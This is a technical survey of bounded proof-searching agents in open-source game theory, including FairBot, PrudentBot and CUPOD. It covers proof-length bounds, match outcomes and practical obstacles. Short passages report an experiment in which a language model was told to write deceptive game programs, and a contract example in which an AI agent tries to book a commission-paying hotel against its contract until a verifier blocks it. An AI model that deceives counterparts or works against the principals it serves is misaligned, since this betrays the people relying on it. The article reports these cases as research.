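The bounded consistency statement Con_S(n) is the sentence that no proof in S of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. Since S is sound, Con_S(n) is true for every n, and S can prove it for any particular n by a finite check. S doesn't prove Con(S), the general claim that Con_S(n) holds for every n. Con_S(n) is short, because writing n takes only about lg n symbols.

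To see why these statements matter, suppose a program with budget k searches for a proof of a false sentence that S can refute in a few lines.

- A contradiction implies everything. If S had a contradiction of slightly fewer than k symbols, it could also derive the false sentence within k symbols. A proof that the search fails therefore yields, with a few more lines, a proof of Con_S(n) for some n just below k.
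- If the search succeeded, the proof it found and the refutation would together form a contradiction of slightly more than k symbols. A proof of Con_S(n) for some n just above k therefore yields a proof that the search fails.

Proving that such a search fails is thus about as hard as proving Con_S(k).

In 1979, the logician Harvey Friedman showed that a system's shortest proof of its own bounded consistency up to n has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0 (as recounted in Pudlák 2017, *Incompleteness in the finite domain*). His method resembles the AntiBot argument. Let δ(n) be a sentence that means "this sentence has no proof of at most n symbols".

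1. Like the sentence about AntiBot, δ(n) is true, but all its proofs have more than n symbols.
2. If δ(n) did have a proof of at most n symbols, S could check that proof and so prove that it exists. This would contradict δ(n), so S would have a contradiction of some length m, which depends on how many symbols the checking takes.
3. S can reproduce this reasoning briefly, so a short argument leads from Con_S(m) to δ(n). A proof of Con_S(m) must therefore have roughly n symbols or more, since otherwise δ(n) would have too short a proof.

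The lower bound on proof length improves when checking takes less work. With the degree-16 bound known for S, m is about n¹⁶, so the argument shows only that a proof of Con_S(m) needs at least about m^(1/16) symbols. For m = 10³², that is 100 symbols, ignoring constants.

Pudlák improved the lower bound to about n/log² n for proof systems with the C-rule. This rule lets a proof go from "some x has property φ" to "c has property φ", where c is a new name, so later lines can mention c without describing it again.

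Friedman had also asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist. Pudlák showed that they do for many systems, including PA. PA can define truth for sentences up to any given complexity, though not for all its sentences at once. A proof of n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity, so PA can show that every line of such a proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it is not among those lines. The truth definition and the argument together take only polynomially many symbols.

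### Which bounds apply to the agents' system?

S differs from PA in having two constants for the two actions. Replacing them with 0 and 1 turns a proof in S into a proof in PA of nearly the same length.

The format of the proofs matters more. In S, a proof is a tree, so an argument that uses the same intermediate result twice has to prove it twice. Pudlák warns that rewriting an ordinary proof as a tree may make it exponentially longer, but Freund and Pakhomov cite a result by Jan Krajíček that the length need only grow polynomially. They also cite a result by Eder that S's kind of calculus (a sequent calculus, whose lines are finite sets of formulas) is polynomially equivalent to the more usual kind. Given these results, polynomial bounds carry over to S, but exact exponents may not.

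| Length of the shortest proof of Con_S(n) | Systems that the result covers | Does it hold for S? |
|---|---|---|
| at least n^ε | all sufficiently strong systems | yes |
| at least about n/log² n | systems with the C-rule | not known |
| at most a polynomial in n | PA and many others | yes |
| at most a multiple of n | systems with finitely many axioms and the C-rule | not known |

S has infinitely many axioms, because induction gives a separate axiom for each property.

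Some matches between agents depend more precisely on whether Con_S(n) has a proof of about n symbols, allowing only an extra term of order (log n)². None of the bounds in the table would settle this, even if they all applied to S. For n = 2²⁰ (roughly a million), a lower bound of n/log² n is only about 2,600 symbols, while an upper bound of 10n is about ten million. The answer may also depend on details of the proof system. Critch assumed a system with abbreviations, which let a long expression be written out only once, but S has no abbreviations.

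### FairBot against CupodTrollBot

The same paper describes a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD(k):

```
CupodTrollBot_k(X):
    if S proves "X is the program CUPOD(k)" in at most k symbols:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Against FairBot_k, CupodTrollBot_k searches for a proof of a false sentence, finds none at any budget, and so cooperates. FairBot_k cooperates only if it can prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot_k will cooperate, which requires proving that a search with the same budget as its own fails. If such a proof fits within k symbols, both cooperate. Otherwise, FairBot_k defects and gets 3 while CupodTrollBot_k gets 0. A proof that fits would also yield a proof in S of Con_S(n) in about n symbols, and whether one exists is an open question.

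CupodTrollBot causes this difficulty only because it compares texts by searching for a proof. A program that compared the two texts directly would make the same moves, but the result of its comparison would have a short proof in S, so FairBot_k would cooperate with it for large enough k. FairBot would also cooperate with CupodTrollBot_k if FairBot's search limit were much larger than k.

Other programs cause the same problem without searching for proofs. DBot, which comes from an online tournament, simulates its opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite of the opponent's move. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot because its search fails, so DBot cooperates with FairBot_k. But FairBot_k can prove that DBot cooperates only if it can verify that its own search against DefectBot fails.

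The paper examines 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself. It settles 69 of them and reduces the other nine to questions like this one. For its simulations, it assumes that the proofs don't fit, then repeats the calculations assuming they do.

### PrudentBot with a single budget

The unlimited PrudentBot uses PA for its cooperation test and PA+1 for its DefectBot test. PrudentBot_k, the version in the paper, instead runs both tests in S, each with a budget of k symbols.

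FairBot_k passes the DefectBot test only if S can prove in at most k symbols that FairBot_k's search against DefectBot fails. PrudentBot_k has the same problem with a copy of itself, because it too defects against DefectBot only when a search fails. The matches that depend on whether such proofs fit come out as follows:

| PrudentBot_k's opponent | If the proofs fit | If the proofs don't fit |
|---|---|---|
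| FairBot_k | both cooperate | both defect |
| PrudentBot_k | both cooperate | both defect |
| CIMCIC(k) | both cooperate | both defect |
| EBot | both cooperate | PrudentBot_k defects, EBot cooperates |
| CUPOD(k) | both defect | PrudentBot_k defects, CUPOD(k) cooperates |
| DIMDID(k) | both defect | PrudentBot_k defects, DIMDID(k) cooperates |

EBot, another tournament program, simulates its opponent against several test programs. PrudentBot_k defects against the other eight programs in either case. If the proofs don't fit within the length limit, it therefore cooperates with none of the fourteen, not even its own copy. The unlimited PrudentBot also fails to cooperate with FairBot and itself if both of its tests use PA.

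Neither column matches the unlimited agents in every case. The unlimited PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, as in the middle column. But when it plays CUPOD, PA can prove neither that CUPOD cooperates nor that PrudentBot defects, so both agents take their default actions, as in the right-hand column.

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues were confident that such differences wouldn't arise. They reasoned about unlimited agents because the proofs are tidier, and wrote that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold" for versions that halt. Critch and colleagues were less sure that existing results in logic could establish this for every modal agent, and they posed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. The 2026 paper says that one does exist, and gives the outcomes above. But this program may defect against its own copy, so it is hardly a replacement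 for PrudentBot.

### Can a larger budget do the work of PA+1?

A designer can avoid the problem by keeping the stronger axioms. Pudlák observes that a system proving Con(S) can prove Con_S(n) in a number of symbols proportional to log n, because it only needs to substitute n into the general statement. If PrudentBot_k ran its DefectBot test in S plus Con(S), the proof about FairBot_k would fit easily within the length limit for large k.

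A larger budget can also replace the extra axiom. Suppose PrudentBot keeps S for both tests and a budget of k for the cooperation test, but gets a budget K for the DefectBot test. Let K be exponential in k and large enough for S to write out a complete check of all strings of up to k symbols. Then PrudentBot and FairBot_k cooperate for large k:

1. FairBot_k's search against DefectBot fails. The complete check proves this in at most K symbols, so FairBot_k passes the DefectBot test.
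2. FairBot_k has to prove in only k symbols that it passes. It can't write out the check, but S can prove for every k at once that a suitable proof *exists*. If the search fails, the check is such a proof. If the search succeeded, S would have proved something that it can easily refute. It would then prove everything, including that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, with only a few more lines. In both cases there is a proof of at most K symbols.
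3. The general argument in step 2 has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k symbols, so it fits into FairBot_k's budget.
4. What remains is the usual situation in which each agent cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, both cooperate.

The unlimited agents use the same idea, since PA can prove that a proof in PA+1 exists even though PA cannot prove Con(PA). The same argument shows that two copies of this PrudentBot also cooperate. This PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, because a sound system cannot prove that CooperateBot defects, whatever its budget. So for PrudentBot, the 2014 claim holds if "the right parameters" may include two different budgets.

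Pudlák's upper bound suggests that K can be polynomial in k rather than exponential, provided that S can also verify his construction for all n at once.

But no single K is enough for every FairBot. If m is so large that m^ε is well above K, then by Friedman's lower bound, no proof of at most K symbols shows that FairBot_m's search against DefectBot fails. This PrudentBot therefore defects against FairBot_m, and FairBot_m defects too. The budgets behave much like the levels PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, where a DefectBot test also has to be stronger than the search it verifies.

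If an opponent searches for proofs in a stronger system, verifying that its search failed may take longer still. Pudlák conjectures that a system T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency statements for T plus Con(T). Freund and Pakhomov note that proving this would also prove P ≠ NP. They also show that not every unprovable axiom has this effect, since PA has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for PA plus its "slow consistency", a sentence weaker than Con(PA) that PA still can't prove. Probably no single system has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for all the others. Khaniki (2019), in *New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain*, recalls that such a system exists only if some method of proving propositional tautologies is optimal, meaning its proofs are never more than polynomially longer than those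 of any other method.

### FairBot_k against CUPOD(k)

The outcome of FairBot_k's match with CUPOD(k) also depends on failed searches, but, as described earlier, swapping the two actions shows that FairBot_k defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates at every budget. The proof compares the two searches, so it needs no estimate of proof length.

A proof in S remains valid after the swap because S includes the axiom about the two action constants in both orders. The proof's length stays the same because every symbol counts as one.

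The swap must also turn the name of one program into the name of the other. A sentence would normally refer to a program by its code number, which contains no constants to swap. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* therefore gives FairBot_k and CUPOD(k) names that both contain the smaller of their two code numbers, along with the two action constants. The order of the constants determines which program the name refers to, so swapping the constants exchanges the names.

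Now compare what the agents search for:

1. FairBot_k searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with FairBot_k. Swapping the actions in this sentence gives "FairBot_k defects against CUPOD(k)", which is exactly what CUPOD(k) tries to prove.
2. Swapping preserves length, so one of these sentences has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when the other does. Either both searches succeed or both fail.
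3. If both succeeded, CUPOD(k) would defect although S had proved that it cooperates. S is sound, so both searches fail.
4. Each agent takes its default action. FairBot_k defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

Unlike results that depend on Löb's theorem, this one doesn't require k to be large. Each agent searches for a proof of a true sentence and fails to find one. CUPOD(k) cooperates and FairBot_k defects, and S proves both facts, but only in more than k symbols. The outcome is the same without a limit on proof length, but in that case PA can't prove either of the corresponding sentences.

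The result depends on equal budgets. Suppose FairBot's budget K is exponentially larger than CUPOD's budget k. A proof that FairBot_K defects would have to show that a search with budget K fails, which takes far more than k symbols by Friedman's bound. CUPOD(k) therefore finds no such proof and cooperates. FairBot_K's budget is large enough to check CUPOD(k)'s entire search, so it proves that CUPOD(k) cooperates, and cooperates too. If CUPOD has the much larger budget instead, the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped shows that both defect.

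| Budgets | FairBot plays | CUPOD plays |
|---|---|---|
| equal | D | C |
| FairBot's is exponentially larger | C | C |
| CUPOD's is exponentially larger | D | D |

An agent with a sufficiently larger budget can work out what its opponent does and make the same move. But in this match, FairBot gets only 2 when its budget is much larger, compared with 3 when the budgets are equal.

### CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k)

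The swapping argument doesn't settle CUPOD(k)'s match with CIMCIC(k), the agent that cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Swapping the actions in CIMCIC gives DIMDID, not CUPOD, so the two searches don't have to succeed or fail together.

Critch and colleagues listed this match as an open problem and ruled out only one outcome. CUPOD(k) can't defect while CIMCIC(k) cooperates, because CUPOD(k) defects only after proving that its opponent does. The 2026 paper shows that the remaining three outcomes correspond exactly to the possible results of the two searches, for all large k:

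| CIMCIC(k) proves that its cooperation implies CUPOD(k)'s | CUPOD(k) proves that CIMCIC(k) defects | CUPOD(k) plays | CIMCIC(k) plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | C | C |
| no | yes | D | D |
| no | no | C | D |

CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) can both defect only if the shortest proof in S that CIMCIC(k) defects is nearly k symbols long. Any proof that CIMCIC(k) defects can be extended by a few lines to prove "if CIMCIC(k) cooperates, CUPOD(k) cooperates", because the first half of that statement is false. If the extended proof also fitted into k symbols, CIMCIC(k) would find it and cooperate, and S would have proved something false.

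If either search succeeded, S would have a proof of Con_S(n) for some n just below k, in barely more than k symbols. Showing that every proof of Con_S(n) in S needs substantially more than n symbols would therefore show that both searches fail for large k. CUPOD(k) would then cooperate and CIMCIC(k) would defect, as they do when their searches have no length limit. Showing that about n symbols are enough wouldn't settle the match so directly, because it wouldn't by itself show that either agent finds the proof it is looking for.

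## Can proof-searching agents be run in practice?

FairBot_k always halts, and Critch proved that two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough, but these results don't show that the match can be run in practice. Far less progress has been made on running such agents than on defining them or proving what they do. In 2013 LaVictoire called cooperation by Löb's theorem "a far cry from a practical approach", and one reason, the amount of computation the search requires, still applies.

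### The cost of trying every string

Suppose the proof system has an alphabet of 100 symbols and FairBot_k has a budget of 1,000 symbols, about a fifth of a page. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, strings of that length. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ strings a second would check about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year, enough to cover all strings of up to 12 symbols. Each further symbol multiplies the work by 100.

Checking a proof takes much less computation than searching for one. A checker confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, which takes an ordinary computer well under a second for a 1,000-symbol proof. (The sixteenth-power bound discussed earlier applies to the length of a proof *in S* that another proof exists, which the checker doesn't have to write out.) Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, relate this gap between checking and searching to the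 P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

The running time also depends on the outcome. FairBot_k stops at the first proof it finds, but it has to try every string before it defects. Even against DefectBot, whose code is one line long, it tries all 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings.

An agent could shorten its search by also looking for a proof that its opponent defects, and defecting as soon as it finds one. If S is sound, an opponent that provably defects doesn't also provably cooperate, so this shortcut never leads to a wrong move. But it interferes with the argument from Löb's theorem, which needs S to prove that the agent cooperates whenever a proof of cooperation exists. S would then have to prove that no proof of defection comes first, which in general requires proving part of its own consistency.

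### Trying the Löb-style proof first

Critch and colleagues suggest changing the search order. If each FairBot_k first tries the proof that two FairBots cooperate, both stop "in a tiny fraction of a second". The bounded version of Löb's theorem still applies, because it doesn't depend on the order in which the agents examine strings.

With this order, the agents can cooperate even with a huge budget, because the length of the proof hardly depends on k. In the earlier example with invented figures, a general argument of a million symbols guaranteed cooperation only for budgets of about 10⁹⁶. Since 10⁹⁶ has about 320 binary digits, the whole proof would be only slightly longer than a million symbols, and the agents would never reach the other strings.

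The source code must still include the exhaustive search, although it never runs in this match. If the program stopped after checking one string, S could no longer prove from the code that the program cooperates whenever a proof of at most k symbols exists. Löb's theorem requires this implication as an assumption.

Somebody would also have to write out the proof, because the existing theorems show that it exists without producing it. A designer cannot paste the proof into the program, because a proof that quotes the program's full source code would then have to contain itself. The program could instead store a template of the proof and fill in its own source code by quining, the technique that Howard's self-recognising program used.

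A stored proof helps only against the opponents it covers. For others, Critch and colleagues expect agents to need the heuristics that proof software already uses. They pose as an open problem whether two FairBots with heuristic proof search can cooperate and halt on an ordinary retail computer, and they conjecture that the answer is yes. They also ask how much the two implementations may differ, since a search that allows for more variation is likely to be slower. Levine's proposed experiment, a limited proof search for two small agents in a weak system, would be a more modest start.

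### Letting the opponent supply the proof

An opponent's designer who wants FairBot_k to cooperate could also attach the proof to the opponent's program. The designer knows the code best and benefits if FairBot_k finds the proof quickly. If the proof is invalid, FairBot_k loses only the time it takes to reject it.

The idea has a precedent in proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. A program arrives with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Ciliberto and colleagues apply this to contracts between parties that use AI agents. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that limits spending to 2,000 euros and allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. With every request, the agent must submit a Lean proof that the request complies with the contract. A program called the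 Airlock determines what the agent must prove, checks the proof and carries out the request only if the proof is valid. When the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, the required statement is false, so the Airlock rejects any proof the agent submits.

The Airlock does no searching, but two FairBots can't both drop their searches so easily. Suppose each program checks only the proof attached to the other. To show that a program cooperates, a proof must show that the program's check succeeds, so each proof must show that the other is valid. The direct way to do this is to record the whole check, which takes more symbols than the proof being checked. Each proof would then have to be longer than the other, which is impossible. If both programs keep an exhaustive search as a fallback, each proof only has to show that *some* suitable proof exists, and Löb's theorem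 provides that.

Both remedies speed up cooperation but not defection. If there is no proof within the length limit that the opponent cooperates, FairBot_k must still finish the full search before it defects. A tournament could impose a time limit and count a failure to answer in time as defection, which keeps FairBot_k safe. But S would then have to prove that the search finds the right proof in time, not just that one exists.

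Glass (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calling it "hopeless in practice" to verify an opponent's program if its author is hostile. As evidence, Glass cites a 2013 tournament in which the programs received each other's source code and the top three ignored it and played at random. But FairBot_k defects if it finds no proof, so it doesn't need to analyze hostile code. It needs proofs only about opponents that cooperate, and their designers have a reason to make the code easy to verify. Glass also writes that proof-based cooperation works only for agents written in a special fragment of provability logic, but this overlooks Critch's theorem about ordinary programs that halt.

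### Proving outcomes without running the programs

A mathematician can often predict the result of a search without running it. For example, the soundness of S is enough to show that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so none of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ checks has to be run. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* works out the result of every match this way, because the searches are finite but "computationally impractical".

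The paper's Lean formalization has 159,000 lines, including about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, the main statements and the overall structure, and left most of the coding to AI agents. Some proofs about matches were written by hand, while others came from an agent that proposed proofs and tested them with Lean's checker. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the project builds on doesn't have to trust the agents or read every line, and needs to check only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean.

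Current AI provers can therefore work out what proof-searching programs do, at least for programs this small. But FairBot_k couldn't use their proofs directly, because they are Lean proofs *about* S and FairBot_k accepts only proofs *in* S.

### Eight programs in competition

Given these outcomes, the paper examines which programs players would choose. Its main experiment uses eight: CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot_k, CUPOD(k), TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot and OBot. OBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. A player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

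Players may choose a program at random with fixed probabilities. The equilibria fall into three groups:

| Group | Programs that players choose | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | FairBot_k, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| Full defection | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0 | 0 |

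In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses FairBot_k with probability at least 1/9. This bound follows from the payoffs. Let c be the probability that the opponent chooses CooperateBot and t the probability that it chooses TitForTatBot, so it chooses FairBot_k with probability 1 − c − t.

1. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the others, for an average of 3c. This must not exceed 2, so c is at most 2/3.
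2. A player who switches to OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from FairBot_k. So 2c + 3t must not exceed 2 either.
3. Under these two limits, c + t is largest when c is 2/3 and t is 2/9. The total is then 8/9, which leaves 1/9 for FairBot_k.

FairBot_k thus protects the more trusting programs, and a small share of it is enough.

The population simulations mentioned earlier started from 1,000 randomly drawn populations, and all of them ended in full cooperation. FairBot_k survived every time, with a final share between 15% and 100%. In 955 runs, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived.

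The result is fairly robust. The figures above assume that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the budget, which affects FairBot_k's matches with DBot and EBot. If they do fit, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. Separately, adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program that singles out FairBot_k for defection reduces the number that reach full cooperation to 975. The second program cooperates with DefectBot, so DefectBot gets 3 from it while FairBot_k gets 0.

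The simulations take the outcomes from the proved theorems, so programs aren't penalized for the computing time a proof search would take. If they were, FairBot_k would be at a disadvantage to CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which need almost no computing time.

### When programs know only part of the code

The same paper studies agents that don't see exactly which opponent they face. Each agent receives a list of the eight programs with a probability for each, and the programs most similar to the real opponent get the highest probabilities. The agent applies its usual rule to every program on the list and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed "caution level", such as 0.8.

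Transparency is the average fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so at a transparency of 0.48 the information supplies 1.44 bits on average.

At a caution level of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. These figures measure similarity by how differently two programs behave. The researchers repeated the experiment with a measure based on the structure of the code:

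| Caution level | Transparency needed, similarity of behaviour | Transparency needed, similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation can thus survive without complete knowledge of the opponent's code, but FairBot loses its guarantee against exploitation, because a program that is 80% sure of its opponent may still be facing DefectBot. The single threshold also depends on the assumption that proofs of failed searches don't fit. If they do fit, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears and disappears again at lower transparency levels.

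### Language models and learned policies

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 let players respond to each other's programs, strategies or parameters without any search for proofs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. They asked twelve models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted 88.0% of the programs correctly when the researchers hid the class names, and 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models have overtaken o4-mini, but even a perfect score on this test wouldn't provide FairBot's guarantee, because the people who wrote these programs weren't trying to mislead a language model, as an opponent's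 designer might.

In a further experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for both players. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds, after which the model could read the opponent's program and rewrite its own. Each of the ten runs had ten such stages. The researchers instructed some players to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and mostly settled on variants of copying the opponent's last move. They analysed the opponent's code much less after the first stage.

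In population simulations based on the results, either the cooperative or the deceptive players could take over. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. Players in a repeated game can retaliate, so the cooperation in these experiments may have little to do with reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner state that they used no formal verification.

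In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model read the opponent's program and write the best reply to it. The model then revises the reply using error messages and the payoffs from trial games. They tested this on three coordination games in which both players always get the same payoff. In one game, the players get 11 each if both choose the first action, but lose 30 each if one chooses the second instead. The method found the best outcome in all three games, but it was unstable in a harder task in which two agents collect food together on a grid. These games give a player no reason to exploit its partner, so they don't test whether an agent can cooperate without being exploited, which is FairBot's purpose.

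Glass replaces programs with short documents in plain English, one for each of nine strategies. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads two of them and decides whether one player splits a sum of money equally with the other or keeps it all. Every strategy meets every other in both roles. Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, won. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last.

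When Mirror meets Mirror, its rule allows both to share or both to take. FairBot's rule settles such a case because it refers to provability, but here the language model used judgement and chose sharing. The payoffs also make cooperation attractive. With a sum of 60, a player gains about five times as much when the other shares as it loses by sharing itself, compared with twice as much in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0.

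*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces source code with numbers. Each player i chooses a number θᵢ and cooperates with probability σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number. Each player then adjusts its number step by step in the direction that raises its own payoff.

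Suppose both players' numbers start near 0, so that each cooperates about half the time, and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a player raises its number slightly, its own extra cooperation lowers its payoff by 1 per unit of probability. But the other player's probability of cooperating also rises, by γ times as much, and each unit of that rise adds 2 to the first player's payoff. The net gain is 2γ − 1, so selfish learning moves towards cooperation when γ is greater than 1/2 and towards defection when it is smaller.

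The threshold shows that access to an opponent's parameters can change what selfish players learn. But in this model the coupling is part of the rules, so neither player can choose to ignore the other's number. When Todorov and colleagues let small neural networks learn the coupling as well, players that started with a strong coupling reached cooperation, but those that started with none often did not.

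These four projects run on existing hardware because they use predictions, judgements or a built-in coupling instead of the proofs that FairBot requires.

### Is the code shown the code that runs?

A proof about an opponent's source code is useful only if the opponent runs that code. In Howard's and Tennenholtz's program games, this condition is met because a referee runs the texts that the players submit. Without a referee, a player could show FairBot_k to its opponent and run DefectBot instead. A commenter on LaVictoire's post thought it would be rare to "meet a stranger and have reliable access to their source code".

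*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* considers the case where each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. It proves that if the players don't randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma is then mutual defection, however good the proofs are. The opponent's move depends only on what it sees, so each player can switch to its best action without changing that move, as in the ordinary game.

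Remote attestation is a partial remedy. A processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. The other party then compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, both parties check the Airlock this way before signing a contract, so it doesn't matter who owns the computer. They still have to trust the hardware, the proof checker and the Airlock's software.

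Attestation alone also doesn't make a program's output binding, since its owner might ignore the output and act differently. The Airlock deals with this by holding the money or documents that the contract covers, so the agent can reach them only through requests that the Airlock has checked.

### Can anyone prove what a large neural network will do?

If the opponent is a neural network, its weights take the place of source code. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why another network can't simply read them. First, the network doing the reading needs an input large enough for all of the opponent's weights, so if two networks have to read each other, each has to be larger than the other. Second, very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights but not what the network does.

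A proof searcher faces a different difficulty, which is the length of the proofs. A network that gives an answer of limited length always halts, so if its calculation involves no randomness, the answer can be proved in PA by recording every step. But a network with a billion weights carries out roughly two billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it processes, so the proof would run to many billions of symbols. That is still far less than 10²⁰⁰⁰, and an opponent could in principle supply such a proof.

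However, the record covers only one input, so it doesn't show how the network would respond to others. The Löb argument needs the general fact that the opponent cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot_k cooperates. In FairBot_k's own code, this fact follows from a single "if" statement. A network's weights contain no such statement, and even a network that has always responded to proofs in tests may not do so in every case.

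Designers can avoid having to prove anything about a neural network by having it write an ordinary program that plays the game. A proof would then only have to cover the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner and Lin and colleagues used this setup in their experiments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether programs written by language models can meet machine-checked standards of safety.

Ciliberto and colleagues keep the network but check each of its actions, so their guarantees hold whatever the network does. Similarly, a FairBot could be a short program that uses a network to generate a proof that the opponent cooperates, checks the proof, and returns C only if the proof is valid. This program would be unexploitable even if the network were unreliable or adversarial. But to prove that the program cooperates, an opponent would have to prove that the network finds a valid proof, unless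 the program tries every string when the network fails.

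## Can computable agents cooperate without proofs?

They can, by running each other's code. SimBot, which simulates its opponent and copies the move, never finishes against its own copy, but a small random element solves this. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program called ε-grounded FairBot, which occasionally cooperates without looking at its opponent:

```
GroundedFairBot(X):
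    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

ε is a small positive number. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use 0.01.

### Why the simulations end

When two copies play each other, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each program in this chain has a probability ε of ending it. The probability of at least n simulations is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its expected length is (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or roughly 1/ε when ε is small. If ε = 0.01, the expected length is 99 simulations, and about one chain in 23,000 reaches 1,000.

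The last program in the chain returns C. Each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran, so the first program also returns C. Two copies therefore always cooperate, even though they draw different random numbers and so usually run chains of different lengths.

### What an opponent gains by defecting

Suppose an opponent cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot with probability a. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability b = ε + (1 − ε)a. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so the opponent's average payoff is

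1 − a + 2b = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's payoff increases with a, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. DefectBot gets only 1 + 2ε, or 1.02 when ε is 0.01. Two copies are therefore in program equilibrium. If ε is above 1/2, the opponent does better by defecting. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and is 2/3 when they are 4, 3, 1 and 0.

ε-grounded FairBot isn't unexploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The loss is small, however. An opponent's average payoff exceeds ε-grounded FairBot's by 3(b − a) = 3ε(1 − a), which is never more than 3ε. An opponent that flips a coin will defect against a cooperating ε-grounded FairBot about a quarter of the time, but the reverse happens almost as often.

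OppositeBot, which runs its opponent and makes the opposite move, also gains little. A program that always halts and doesn't randomise always makes the wrong move against its OppositeBot. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with its OppositeBot with probability 1/(2 − ε), just over half, while OppositeBot cooperates just under half the time.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The innermost program in the chain plays the first round, and each program around it responds to the round before. Oesterheld uses the same method to convert other repeated-game strategies into programs, provided the strategies depend only on the opponent's last move. The programs inherit properties of the strategies, such as how much an opponent can outscore them.

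Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld said this isn't obviously a mistake. A player might choose at random from a ladder of programs like the one above, with CooperateBot at the bottom. An opponent that sees CooperateBot then can't tell whether it is playing the real game or being tested by the program one level up. But in a real tournament, Oesterheld said, he would mostly try to exploit CooperateBots, because many entrants have barely thought about the game.

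### Simulating more than one player

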